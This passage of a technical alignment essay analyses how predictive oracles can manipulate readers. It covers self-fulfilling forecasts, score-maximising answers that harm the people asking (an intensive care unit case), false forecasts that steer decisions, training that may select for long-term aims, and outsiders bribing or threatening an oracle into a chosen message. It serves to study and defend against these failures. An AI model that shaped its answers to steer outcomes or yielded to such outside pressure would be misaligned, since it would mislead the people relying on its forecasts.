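Giving published answers zero reward removes the incentive to manipulate readers only if the oracle doesn't try to increase its later rewards. Otherwise, it could use a published answer to make next month's questions easier without reducing its current reward. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs therefore treat each question as a separate episode that ends with its own reward.

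Specifying such a reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce an oracle that pursues nothing else. A commenter on Dai's post imagined a training method that leaves a model unchanged whenever it succeeds and scrambles it completely whenever it fails. Each decision to keep or scramble the model depends only on the latest episode, but the models that survive for long will be ones whose behaviour also helps them succeed in future episodes.

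Christiano replied that most learning algorithms in common use roughly converge to doing well within each episode. But Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought that models with longer-term aims might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if training doesn't reward those aims. Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment to settle the matter. The zero reward removes one reason for such aims to develop, but it doesn't prove that they won't.

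### Other oracles' answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after one oracle's answer is erased, people must not put the same question to another oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle could anticipate the second query and predict a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer.

In their toy world, a bank and a newspaper each run a counterfactual oracle, and investors who miss one forecast rely on the other. A company would earn 6 if nobody published anything. If the newspaper forecasts 6 while the bank's forecast is erased, the company earns 7.8, so the bank's oracle learns to forecast 7.8. When the newspaper's forecast is erased, investors read the bank's 7.8, the company earns 8.88, and the newspaper's oracle learns to forecast 8.88. The forecasts climb towards 10.5, the self-consistent answer, even though each oracle earns rewards only when nobody reads its own forecast.

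Neither oracle is trying to manipulate anyone here, and neither needs an agreement with the other. Oracles that can predict one another might also cooperate deliberately, which is harder to prevent.

The bank and the newspaper could fix the problem by sharing one random draw that erases both forecasts together. A commenter on Armstrong's contest suggested a rule that also covers later questions, under which people stop using oracles for N days whenever the system erases a forecast for N days ahead. Since erasures are rare, insurance could cover the losses. But both remedies require everyone who runs an influential oracle on the same subject to take part, and a competitor who publishes during the pause would spoil the grading for the rest.

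### Questions that suit the design

Every question needs an automated way to check the answer, as Armstrong reminded contestants, and the grade must arrive before the episode ends. The answer must also be checkable when nobody has received it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment even after the answer is erased. A hospital that tested treatments only when the oracle recommended them would learn nothing useful from the oracle.

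*Contest* offers a way around this for choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funders ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. If the system erases the answer, they pick two teams at random, support both for a year, and compare them. This gives the oracle the right incentive, but it may rarely be graded. If a grade requires the named team to be one of the two, and one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle will get a grade about once in fifty million questions. That might be enough for an oracle that reasons about its incentives, but not for one that has to learn from its own grades.

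Predicting human work is more practical. Another contestant proposed asking which posts on an AI safety forum would be the most highly rated in a future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. If the answer is erased, people write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the predictions resemble them. Otherwise, readers get something like those posts early. The program would need protection from answers that exploit flaws in how it measures resemblance.

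Heitzig has a more basic objection to this approach. Anyone who reads an answer knows it wasn't erased, so they know its assumption that nobody would read it is false. If the outcome depends on what people come to believe, the answer describes a different world from the one the reader is in. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A confident answer would encourage her and attract investors, and a bleak one would do the opposite, so her actual chance of success may be far from what it would be if nobody read the answer.

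The objection has little force for some questions. An earthquake forecast is the same in both worlds if it covers only the earthquake and not the number of people injured. For warnings, people want to know what would happen in the unread world. As Holtman observes, someone who asks about future risks hopes the forecast will prove false because people act on it. A health ministry can learn what it needs to prevent from a forecast that an epidemic will kill 10,000 people if nobody heeds the warning. A forecast that already allowed for the ministry's response might be low enough to make the response look unnecessary.

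Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: another copy of the system estimates whether showing people the original answer would cause harm. This could stop a dangerous answer from reaching its readers, but it would not change the answer. Heitzig's founder would still not learn what her chances will be once she and her investors have read the forecast. Heitzig thinks an oracle should answer that question directly, and proposes that it report a set of probabilities when more than one would come true if reported.

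## Answers that must stay true after they are read

In Heitzig's example, a startup founder wants to know how likely her company is to succeed once she and her investors have read the forecast. She needs a self-consistent answer, but there may be several or none. Even when there is exactly one, an oracle may score better by giving a different answer.

### Two versions of the condition

Let B be the event in question and p the probability that the oracle announces. In the evidential framing, p is self-consistent if

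P(B | answer = p) = p.

In the counterfactual framing, it is self-consistent if

P(B | do(answer = p)) = p.

As with confident wording, the two can disagree when some earlier factor, which the oracle can't observe, influences both the answer and the event.

Suppose that half of all new products are sound and half are flawed. Sound products succeed 80% of the time, flawed ones succeed 20% of the time, and everyone ignores forecasts. In the past, the oracle answered 80% for every sound product and 20% for every flawed one, but it can't observe what led it to tell them apart. Under the evidential condition, both answers are self-consistent, because the products that received each answer succeeded at that rate. The oracle could therefore use its record to justify either answer for any product. Under the counterfactual condition, only 50% is self-consistent, because the oracle's answer doesn't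 affect whether a product succeeds. If it started answering 80% every time, only half of those products would succeed.

Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to treat its released answers as interventions. When the predictor supposes that it gives a certain answer, it can then change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. A product is already either sound or unsound when the predictor answers, so the probability that it is sound stays at 50% whatever answer the predictor supposes.

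This removes the false inference about products, but not readers' reactions, which the answer causes. Below, f(p) stands for P(B | do(answer = p)), so an answer p is self-consistent when f(p) = p.

### No answer, or several

On a graph of f(p) against p, the self-consistent answers are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. A curve without jumps must meet it somewhere, because it can't start below the diagonal at p = 0 or end above it at p = 1. Heitzig recounts that the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon used this kind of argument in 1954 to counter claims that correct public predictions of social events were impossible.

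When people act on a prediction only if it is above a threshold, the outcome can jump at that threshold, leaving the oracle with no answer that stays true. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the oracle announces any figure above 70%, the patient gets the care and the chance falls to 20%. If it announces 70% or less, the patient doesn't get the care and the chance is 90%.

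An oracle gets its best expected quadratic score by announcing exactly 70%, the highest figure that does not trigger the extra care. That score is −(0.7 − 0.9)² − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.13, while any higher announcement has an expected score below −0.41. An oracle that maximises its score would therefore announce 70%, which leaves these patients with a 90% chance of dying.

The founder has the opposite problem, because more than one forecast would come true. In Heitzig's example, announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success makes that the true chance. The 80% forecast is unstable. If the oracle announces 82%, the true chance is slightly above 82%. Correcting the forecast raises the chance again, and repeated corrections lead to 90%. Starting from 78%, they lead down to 10%. The 10% and 90% forecasts are stable. For example, announcing 12% produces a chance of about 11%, so corrections bring the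 forecast back to 10%.

The founder asked what her chances were, and the facts before the oracle answers are compatible with either 10% or 90%. By picking one, the oracle largely determines whether her company succeeds, but her question gives it no basis for choosing. Answering 90% would presumably suit the founder, but a rule of always reporting the highest self-consistent probability would be disastrous if someone asked about a run on a bank. Choosing well in both cases requires knowing which outcomes are good and for whom.

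Sometimes a whole range of answers is self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of an increase equals the chance the oracle announces, but is never below 25% or above 75%. Every announcement from 25% to 75% is therefore correct. Over 100 steps, an oracle that always announces 75% will raise the number by 50 on average, and one that always announces 25% will lower it by 50.

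### Searching for predictable outcomes

An oracle that maximises its score also has a reason to prefer some of these answers to others. Suppose it forecasts a share price x under the quadratic rule. Let f(x) now be the average price after that forecast and g(x) its standard deviation. The expected score is

−(x − f(x))² − g(x)².

In the following example, a forecast of 100 leaves the market trading normally and actively. A forecast near 40 causes a crash, and regulators then restrict trading so tightly that the price barely moves.

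| Forecast | Average price afterwards | Standard deviation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | −100 |
| 40 | 40 | 3 | −9 |
| 38 | 39 | 1 | −2 |

Forecasts of 100 and 40 are both self-consistent, but forecasting 40, which causes the crash, earns the oracle a much better score. It can do better still by forecasting 38, which isn't self-consistent, because the calmer market raises its score more than being off by 1 lowers it. Letting the oracle consider more forecasts also makes it more likely to find a freak case, such as a forecast of 73.02 that leads someone to falsify the price records to match. If it could only forecast multiples of ten, it couldn't choose 38 or 73.02, but it would still cause the crash by forecasting 40.

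A simpler oracle might announce the average of past prices and update it as new ones arrive. If prices start near 100 and that forecast is stable, the oracle will probably keep forecasting about 100, despite the worse score. Such an oracle doesn't search for predictable outcomes, but its answer depends on where prices started.

Hudson points out that developers needn't program an oracle to search for high-scoring predictions. A model could learn to do this during training, or developers and customers could repeatedly keep whichever models score best.

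### Why the best-scoring answer can be false

The founder's self-consistent answers of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of −0.09. On the curve Heitzig uses, however, announcing 0% gives her a 5% chance of success, and announcing 100% gives her a 95% chance. Either way the expected score is −0.05² − 0.05 × 0.95 = −0.05. An oracle that maximises this score would therefore tell her either that she is certain to fail or that she is certain to succeed, and the score would not favour one answer over the other.

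The scoring rule squares the error, so small departures from the truth incur only a tiny penalty. If the oracle announces 9% instead of 10%, her true chance of success falls to about 9.5%. The error lowers the oracle's expected score by less than 0.0001, but her failure is now more certain, which raises the score by about 0.004.

An oracle can score higher with an answer that isn't self-consistent, even when a self-consistent one exists and is unique. Suppose the chance of an event is 20% plus half the announced probability. Only 40% is self-consistent, and its expected score is −0.24. Announcing 0% leaves the chance at 20% and scores −0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem for every possible reaction. For yes-or-no questions, though, they construct rules that bring the best-scoring answer as close as one likes to a self-consistent one.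 These rules improve honesty, but they don't settle which self-consistent answer to give when there are several. Strictly proper rules reward certainty even among honest answers, so the oracle will usually still prefer one of them.

### Written rules for choosing

Bengio and colleagues separate prediction from choice. Their predictor, Q, estimates the probability of an event y, given background information x, if the system releases the number q. Ideally, the released number satisfies

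q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

A program outside the predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. The consequences of a release don't feed back into the predictor's training, so training doesn't push the predictor toward one self-consistent answer over another. When several answers are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm.

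This lets people inspect the decision, but someone still has to make it. The harm criterion favours telling the founder 90% only if her company's failure counts as a harm. A rival company might define harm differently, so whoever writes the definition influences which companies succeed.

If no number satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the intensive care unit, that would be 70%, which is off by 20 points, while anything higher is off by at least 50. The fallback would pick the same harmful answer as an oracle that maximises its score. Avoiding this would require ranking the harm criterion above accuracy. The system could then withhold its answer, or release a number known to be false that gets the patient extra care.

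### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of probabilities, C, than pick one. A reader might act on the whole set or only on part of it. He therefore writes f(C′) for the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C′. This includes the empty set, which stands for declining to answer. The set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The report C contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on some part of C, so it stays true even if readers narrow it down before acting.

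Several sets may satisfy this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set. To find it, the oracle starts with the probability of the event if it declines to answer. It adds the probability that would result from reporting that number, then the probabilities that would result from reporting every combination of the numbers so far, and repeats this until the set stops changing. If readers' reactions make no difference, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

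In Heitzig's worked example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. Reporting 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, and further steps would lower it again. She also finds vague answers unsettling, so a wide range moves her chance back towards 40%. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with separate points between there and 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because the process starts below the unstable answer at 80% and never rises above it.

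The founder might reasonably complain that nobody told her 90% was possible. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version, which must include 40% and every self-consistent single answer. For the founder, that means the range from 10% to 90%. If she considers the whole range, her chance of success is about 41%, so the report is true but doesn't help her much in deciding whether to quit her job. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision.

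The smallest set is easier to use if the oracle can report only unbroken ranges. Heitzig proves that, in that case, the answer runs from the chance without a forecast to the self-consistent answer that repeated corrections would reach. The proof assumes that f is continuous and never falls as the announced probability rises, and that readers' reaction to a range is never more extreme than their reactions to the single numbers in it. A founder with the same curve but a greater tolerance for vagueness would hear "10% to 40%".

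However, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If this calmer founder had an 85% chance without a forecast, she would hear "85% to 90%". So although the rule prevents the oracle from choosing which range to report, anyone who can push expectations past 80% before it answers can still change the range.

The oracle must also predict how people would react to many reports they will never receive, and only the report it makes can be checked against events. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others. He chose the formula for the founder's reactions to illustrate the method, and real readers may respond quite differently to a range.

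### Forecasts for each possible action

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) instead have the oracle forecast the outcome separately for each action its readers might take. In one of their examples, policymakers impose social distancing if the predicted chance of a Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. No single forecast can be correct. But the oracle can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, whatever the policymakers then do. Similarly, it can tell the intensive care unit that a patient's chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

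This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. These conditions are hard for the founder to meet because her "action" would have to include how hard she works, whom she hires and how much each investor contributes. Hudson gives a more modest example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The oracle could still steer the diner towards a cheap dish at a restaurant by predicting that they won't enjoy the food there.

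Even with a complete list of actions, the oracle may score higher by giving a false forecast for one action so that people choose another, as in the earlier case of the doctor with two treatments. In the intensive care unit, it could predict a 90% chance of death without extra care and 95% with it. The staff would then withhold the care, and the oracle would score −0.09 instead of the −0.16 it would get for honest forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on how forecasts lead to actions, ordinary scoring rules can't reliably elicit correct forecasts. In the worst cases, readers choose the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to correct, so the oracle scores higher by being wrong about both actions.

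They offer two ways around this result. One is to score the oracle mainly on how well things turn out for the reader, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be less than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, so that the oracle never gains by recommending a worse one. The benefit is easy to specify for a hospital that cares only about survival, but not for most decisions.

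The other is to stop rewarding certainty. The proposed score drops the quadratic rule's penalty for uncertainty in the event itself and counts only the error, (p − f)². Nobody knows f, but it is possible to estimate the error from n similar cases with the same forecast and action. If the event happens in a share s of those cases, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation, so the estimate is right on average even with only two cases. A hospital has many similar patients, but the founder has only one company.

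This score wouldn't distinguish between the founder's answers anyway, since 10%, 80% and 90% all have zero error. The false pair of forecasts in the intensive care unit also gets a perfect score, because the only forecast anyone can check, 90% without extra care, is correct. The oracle no longer gains by lying about the action that isn't taken, but it isn't penalized for lying either.

### Competing predictors

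Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors for forecasts and scoring each by how much it outperforms the others. The decision-maker takes the action with the most attractive forecast from either predictor. With two predictors, the first receives s₁ − s₂ and the second s₂ − s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are their ordinary scores for the action taken. If they make the same forecast, a more predictable action raises both ordinary scores equally, so neither gains.

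Suppose both predictors tell the intensive care unit that 95% of these patients die with extra care and 90% without it. The staff withhold the care, and both predictors score zero. If one predictor instead truthfully reported that only 20% die with extra care, the staff would provide it, and the honest predictor would beat the other by (0.95 − 0.2)², or 0.5625. The shared false forecast therefore isn't an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves that honesty by all predictors is an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that don't build in preferences between outcomes, only this zero-sum kind can provide the necessary incentives.

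The predictors can find the best action by comparing one half of the options with the other, then splitting the better half and repeating until one option is left. About twenty comparisons are enough for a million options. Forecasts for untaken actions may still be wrong, but the decision-maker can give the predictors an incentive to forecast some of them honestly by occasionally choosing at random among actions that are good enough to risk.

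Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. Training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision-maker's choice as well as for predicting its outcome. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became the most accurate about the actions taken, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's benefit both continued to improve.

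Another experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Zero-sum training against an identical copy of the model worked about as well as removing the reward for influencing decisions. Training against a slightly different version, created by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed more of the manipulation and did so faster. Hudson suggests that small disagreements helped because the more accurate version gained when the decision-maker took the action the two versions disagreed about.

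The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. If one predictor has more information than another about a risky operation, it can expect to win whenever the hospital performs that operation, so it has a reason to make the operation look attractive. The experiment with slightly different versions of one model didn't produce such dishonesty. But the versions differed only through random noise, so the experiment is a weak test of how predictors that had learned from different evidence would behave.

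## Other agents that react to the message

Competition between predictors doesn't protect them from the trader who holds a share price at 130 whenever he sees a forecast of 130. If one predictor forecasts 130 and its rival forecasts 100, the price ends at 130, and the predictor that forecast 130 wins by 900 points.

Erasing answers stops this trader only if he needs to see the forecast before he acts. If he has studied the oracle closely enough to predict on Monday what it will forecast on Tuesday, he can act on that prediction even if Tuesday's answer is erased.

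### The argument

The argument that evidential reasoning lets outsiders steer an oracle in this way has four premises:

1. The oracle gives the message with the highest expected score.
2. It gives some weight to the possibility that an outside agent wants it to give a particular message, m*.
3. If that agent expects the oracle to give m*, it makes sure that m* scores well.
4. If the oracle gives m*, that is evidence that the agent expected it to.

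Together, the four premises imply that giving m* would be good news about the oracle's score. An evidential oracle looks for the message that would be the best news, so it gives m* if the news is good enough. An oracle that uses the counterfactual framing can accept all four premises and still answer honestly, because it doesn't count this news in the message's favour.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced Armstrong and O'Rorke's designs, wrote the evidential step as an inequality. Let O(K) be the event that an oracle gives a message from some dangerous set K, and K* the event that another oracle gave one earlier. The commenter expected trouble if

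P(K* | O(K)) > P(K*).

The message changes the oracle's best guess about the past, though not the past itself. The commenter had other oracles in mind, but the same inequality holds for any outsider who forecasts the oracle better than chance.

Rubi and Johannes similarly argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that oracles have more ways to manipulate the world if they consider more than the effects of their answers, because they can also optimise "the evidence provided by their choice".

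### Reading agents and predicting agents

A reading agent reacts to the message after receiving it, like the doctor with two treatments or the trader who waits for the forecast. A predicting agent acts on its own prediction of the message and doesn't need to receive it. It could be a trader who has collected years of the oracle's answers, a company that has obtained the oracle's code, or another oracle. It might make its prediction by running a copy of the oracle.

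On a causal diagram, an agent that reads the message sits between the message and the outcome. If an agent predicts the message instead, the oracle's code and the question lead to both the message and the agent's forecast, and the forecast leads to the outcome. The case of confident wording had the same structure, since good data led to both a confident message and a better score.

Computing do(message) removes the arrows into the message. The oracle still accounts for the message's effect on an agent that reads it, because that path starts at the message, but it no longer treats the message as evidence of what a predicting agent expected. A functional oracle, which chooses as if it fixed the output of its whole decision procedure, does account for the prediction, as an evidential oracle does, because a good forecast depends on that output.

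*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes erasure as cutting the arrow from the answer to the world, but a forecast made beforehand affects the world by a different path.

| Framing | Which answers earn a score | Does the value of a message include readers' reactions? | Does the message count as evidence of a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Answers that people read | Yes | Yes |
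| Counterfactual | Answers that people read | Yes | No |
| Evidential | Unread answers only | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Unread answers only | No | No |

Erasure could even make things cheaper for a predicting trader. If the system erases one answer in a hundred and rewards the oracle only for erased forecasts, he has to hold the price at 130 only when the answer is erased. But in that case buyers won't see the forecast or overpay for his shares. He has a reason to spend the money only if he has bound himself to do so or hopes to profit from later questions.

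Boeken and colleagues' remedy, a separate forecast for each action readers might take, has a similar gap. It requires that no hidden factor influence both the action and the outcome. If there is a trader who predicts the oracle, whatever causes the oracle to forecast 130 is such a factor, because it leads readers to buy, through the published forecast, and also leads the trader to prop up the price.

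### A worked case

Suppose the oracle thinks there is a probability q that an agent exists who predicts its messages, and that such an agent is right 95% of the time. If the agent expected m*, then m* scores 1 and the honest answer scores 0. If the agent didn't expect m*, or doesn't exist, m* scores 0 and the honest answer scores s, which is higher for easier questions.

An evidential oracle reasons that if it gives m*, the agent (if there is one) probably expected it. The expected score is 0.95q. If the oracle answers honestly, it loses only when the agent exists and wrongly expected m*, so the expected score is s(1 − 0.05q). It therefore gives m* when

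q > s / (0.95 + 0.05s).

The threshold is about 0.21 for a hard question with s = 0.2 and about 0.81 for an easy one with s = 0.8. The oracle is most vulnerable to manipulation on hard questions, because it loses little by giving up an honest answer that would have scored badly anyway. Unfortunately, people most want an oracle for these questions.

An oracle that uses the counterfactual framing has some belief r about how likely the agent, if it exists, is to have expected m*. It holds r fixed while it compares messages. Giving m* is then worth qr, and answering honestly is worth s(1 − qr), so it gives m* when

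qr > s / (1 + s).

The right-hand side is about 0.17 for the hard question and 0.44 for the easy one. If the oracle expects to be honest and thinks the agent knows this, r is 0.05. Then qr is at most 0.05, so the oracle stays honest on both questions even if it is certain that the agent exists.

Scoring only erased answers does not change any of these thresholds, provided that the agent also acts on its forecast when the answer is erased. This is because the rule multiplies both expected scores by the same small probability of erasure.

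This is close to Newcomb's problem, with the agent's help in place of the million dollars. When q = 1 and s = 0.2, an oracle that gives m* scores 0.95 on average and an honest one scores 0.19. In Newcomb's problem, a gap like that is the main objection to causal decision theory. But an oracle's developers use the score only to get honest answers, so an oracle that misses out on the agent's help is doing what they hoped.

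### When the oracle expects to give in

The counterfactual oracle's honesty depended on r being low. Suppose instead that the oracle expects to give m*, perhaps because it learned from the records of an earlier version that always gave m*. It would then think a good forecaster would have expected m* too, so r is 0.95. The table gives the expected scores for q = 0.5.

| Oracle | Hard question: m* | Hard question: honest | Easy question: m* | Easy question: honest |
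|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.475 | 0.195 | 0.475 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual, r = 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual, r = 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.105 | 0.475 | 0.42 |

With r = 0.95, the counterfactual oracle gives m* on both questions. Its belief is also correct, since the agent expects m* and the oracle gives it. So there are two equilibria, meaning situations in which the oracle's message is the best one given its beliefs and those beliefs are true. In one, everyone expects honesty and the oracle is honest, and in the other, everyone expects m* and the oracle gives it.

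On the easy question, the counterfactual oracle in the bad equilibrium does worse than the evidential one whenever q is between about 0.47 and 0.81. Unlike the evidential oracle, it can't treat its own honest answer as a sign that the agent expected honesty, so it keeps believing that the agent has probably already ruined the honest answer.

The starting value of r determines which equilibrium the oracle reaches. With q = 0.5, the tipping point is an r of one third for the hard question and about 0.89 for the easy one. A long record of honest answers keeps r low, provided the oracle knows about it. An outsider wants to raise r, and can try to do so by announcing that he has already acted. The announcement needn't be true if the oracle believes it. If he really has fixed the price at 130 regardless of what the oracle says, then 130 is the right forecast, and he has manipulated the market rather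 than the oracle.

The counterfactual framing stops an honest oracle from treating the evidence its own message would provide as a reason to be dishonest, but it doesn't make a dishonest oracle honest again. Developers who rely on this framing also need some control over what the oracle believes others expect of it.

### How probable the outsider has to be

The thresholds of 0.21 and 0.81 apply to an agent that wants a message worth nothing on its own. For most questions, q seems far below both, because it is hard to believe that a capable agent has forecast the answer and is ready to reward a particular message. An agent that wants only a small change to the message needs a much lower q.

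The share price shows how much less. Without interference, it has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the trader forecasts the oracle's message with 95% accuracy and, if he expects a forecast of 100 + D, holds the price at exactly that level. Under the quadratic rule, an evidential oracle prefers 100 + D to 100 when

D² < 90q / (1 − q).

The 90 is the variance of the price, 100, multiplied by 0.95 − 0.05. If q is 1%, the trader can move the forecast by almost 1. If q is 10%, he can move it by about 3, and if q is 50%, by about 9.5. He needs a q of about 91% to get his forecast of 130.

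A low q therefore limits the trader's influence but doesn't remove it. A trader who owns a million shares would welcome a forecast that is too high by 1, and readers would struggle to spot the error when the price normally varies by 10. He can move the forecast further when the price is more volatile.

With traders, the oracle can judge q from ordinary evidence about who owns the shares. A stranger version of the argument concerns agents for which the oracle has no direct evidence. This version starts from the Solomonoff prior, an idealised starting point for learning that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of these programs will contain agents with preferences, since very simple rules can produce rich results. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid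 of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Some of those agents would want to influence anyone who makes predictions with this prior.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, concedes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but lists several demanding conditions that such an agent and its universe would have to meet. The universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly. The agent must have a great deal of computing power and care very much about influencing other universes. The writer guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

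*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further objection that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so an agent inside one of the programs can't strictly use it or simulate someone else using it. This matters less for outsiders who want to steer a real oracle, because a real oracle is a program that runs on a computer, and they only need to forecast it approximately. If the agent in the worked case were right only 70% of the time, the threshold for the hard question would rise only from about 0.21 to 0.26. Still, forecasting a very capable oracle even approximately may take nearly as much computing power as running it.

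Experience should also reduce q. Suppose an oracle starts with q = 0.5, gives m*, and scores 0. If the agent were real, this would happen only 5% of the time, so q falls to about 0.05, well below either threshold. An oracle that keeps learning would soon stop tailoring its answers to agents that don't exist. This protection is weaker if the supposed agent cares about only a few important questions, because its absence from a thousand weather forecasts is weak evidence of what it will do when the oracle advises a central bank.

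### Outsiders who want different messages

The oracle could perhaps ignore all such agents, because if one possible agent wants m*, another may want the opposite. Suppose the oracle assigns probability 0.6 to some agent existing. If there is only one candidate, m* is worth 0.57 on the hard question and the honest answer is worth 0.194. If there are three equally likely candidates, of which at most one exists, and each wants a different message, then each message is worth only 0.19, slightly less than the honest answer.

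That result holds only if the candidates are about equally likely. If one has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.1 each, the most likely one's message is worth 0.38, so the oracle gives that message. *Changing my mind* quotes at length a comment by Wei Dai, who argued that a predictor in this position would be highly motivated to work out the whole distribution of outside influences instead of assuming that they cancel out.

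The influences also wouldn't be spread randomly. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes agents who choose what to influence based partly on the resources required and partly on what others will try to influence. If they avoid targets that many others are trying to influence, a question that few outsiders care about may attract only one such agent. Competition would then protect the oracle best on the questions that attract the most attention. That is better than protecting it best on the most neglected questions, but it leaves many questions with less protection.

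Outsiders with different interests may also want the same message. For example, traders who own different shares might all welcome a forecast that the whole market will rise. Others could settle on a compromise, but if they can't communicate, they may struggle to work out which compromise the rest have chosen.

### What the outsider can offer

An outsider who seems improbable might try to compensate with a bigger reward. If m* could score 1,000 instead of 1, the evidential oracle would answer the hard question with m* once q passed about 0.0002. A ceiling on the score prevents this. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, a perfect forecast earns the highest possible score, which is zero, and an outsider can't raise the score above that no matter how much money they spend.

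A ceiling on the score doesn't stop threats, however, and the quadratic rule sets no floor on the score for quantities such as prices. Suppose the trader still holds the price at 130 if he expects a forecast of 130, but raises it to 1,100 if he expects the honest forecast of 100. An honest forecast then risks a loss of about 1,000,000, while a forecast of 130 adds only 900 to the oracle's loss if he doesn't exist. The q he needs falls from about 91% to about 0.1%. Developers could weaken the threat by scoring any price above 150 as 150 and any price below 50 as 50. He would then need a q of about 27%.

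Limits on the score also matter because, without them, high stakes can outweigh doubts about the reasoning. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) consider an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is correct. They argue that she should follow the evidential theory if much more is at stake according to it, even if she thinks the causal theory is significantly more likely to be right.

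An oracle could be unsure in the same way. Suppose it faces the hard question, the agent certainly exists, and r is 0.05. The evidential framing then favours m* by 0.76, and the counterfactual framing favours honesty by 0.14. An oracle that weighs the two would give m* if its confidence in the evidential framing were above about 16%. This threshold is low, but if scores can only run from 0 to 1, the outsider can't lower it further with bigger promises or threats.

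All this assumes that the oracle maximizes only its score on the current question. If it maximizes its total score over many questions, an outsider can offer it a year of easy questions in return for one bad answer.

### Refusing and randomising

A commenter on *Changing my mind* proposed that the predictor refuse to be influenced, arguing that outsiders try to influence it only because it works, so they would have no motive to try if it were known to ignore them. Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs to choose at all, and can't decide to act independently of them just because those beliefs might be used against it.

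In the worked case, refusal works because an agent that forecasts with 95% accuracy will nearly always foresee the oracle's honesty and leave the outcome alone. But an oracle that wants a high score has no reason to adopt this policy. Refusing to give in to threats makes sense because the threats stop. Here the agent offers a bribe, and an oracle known for refusing bribes merely stops receiving them. The developers would have to build the refusal in.

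Randomness has the same problem. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) analyses an old puzzle in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city it predicts he will choose. If he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, evidential decision theory tells him to use it, because he dies if Death predicts correctly. An oracle that expects a reward for m*, by contrast, earns it only if the agent predicts correctly, so it would rather be as predictable as possible.

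Developers could add the noise themselves, for example by having the system choose at random among answers that are nearly equally good. This makes forecasting harder, but an agent that can't forecast the oracle may still guess. If it guesses m* half the time, whatever the oracle does, the message is no longer evidence of anything and the two framings agree. An oracle facing the hard question would still give m* if q were above one third, because the agent's lucky guesses would make m* score well often enough.

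### An oracle that knows its inclinations

If the agent bases its forecast on the oracle's inclination, an evidential oracle can protect itself as it could in the case of confident wording, by noticing that inclination before it chooses. An oracle that notices it is inclined to be honest can conclude that the agent probably expected honesty. Giving m* at the last moment wouldn't change that conclusion, so m* is worth only 0.05q, and the oracle stays honest.

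However, an oracle that notices that it is inclined to give m* can conclude just as firmly that the agent expected m*. It is then in the position of the counterfactual oracle with r = 0.95, and may give m* on an easy question that it would otherwise answer honestly. Self-knowledge makes the evidential oracle behave like the counterfactual one, with the same two equilibria.

What the agent forecasts also matters. An agent that can follow the oracle's reasoning to the end will foresee a last-minute change of mind, so the final message provides evidence beyond what the oracle's earlier inclination provided.

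An oracle with no model of itself might be safer than one with a partial model. As Heitzig points out, the two framings differ only when the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. Without such a model, a predictor cannot infer from having given m* that someone must have expected it. But a predictor that learns from records that include its own past answers might still pick up the connection.

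### An oracle that selects nothing

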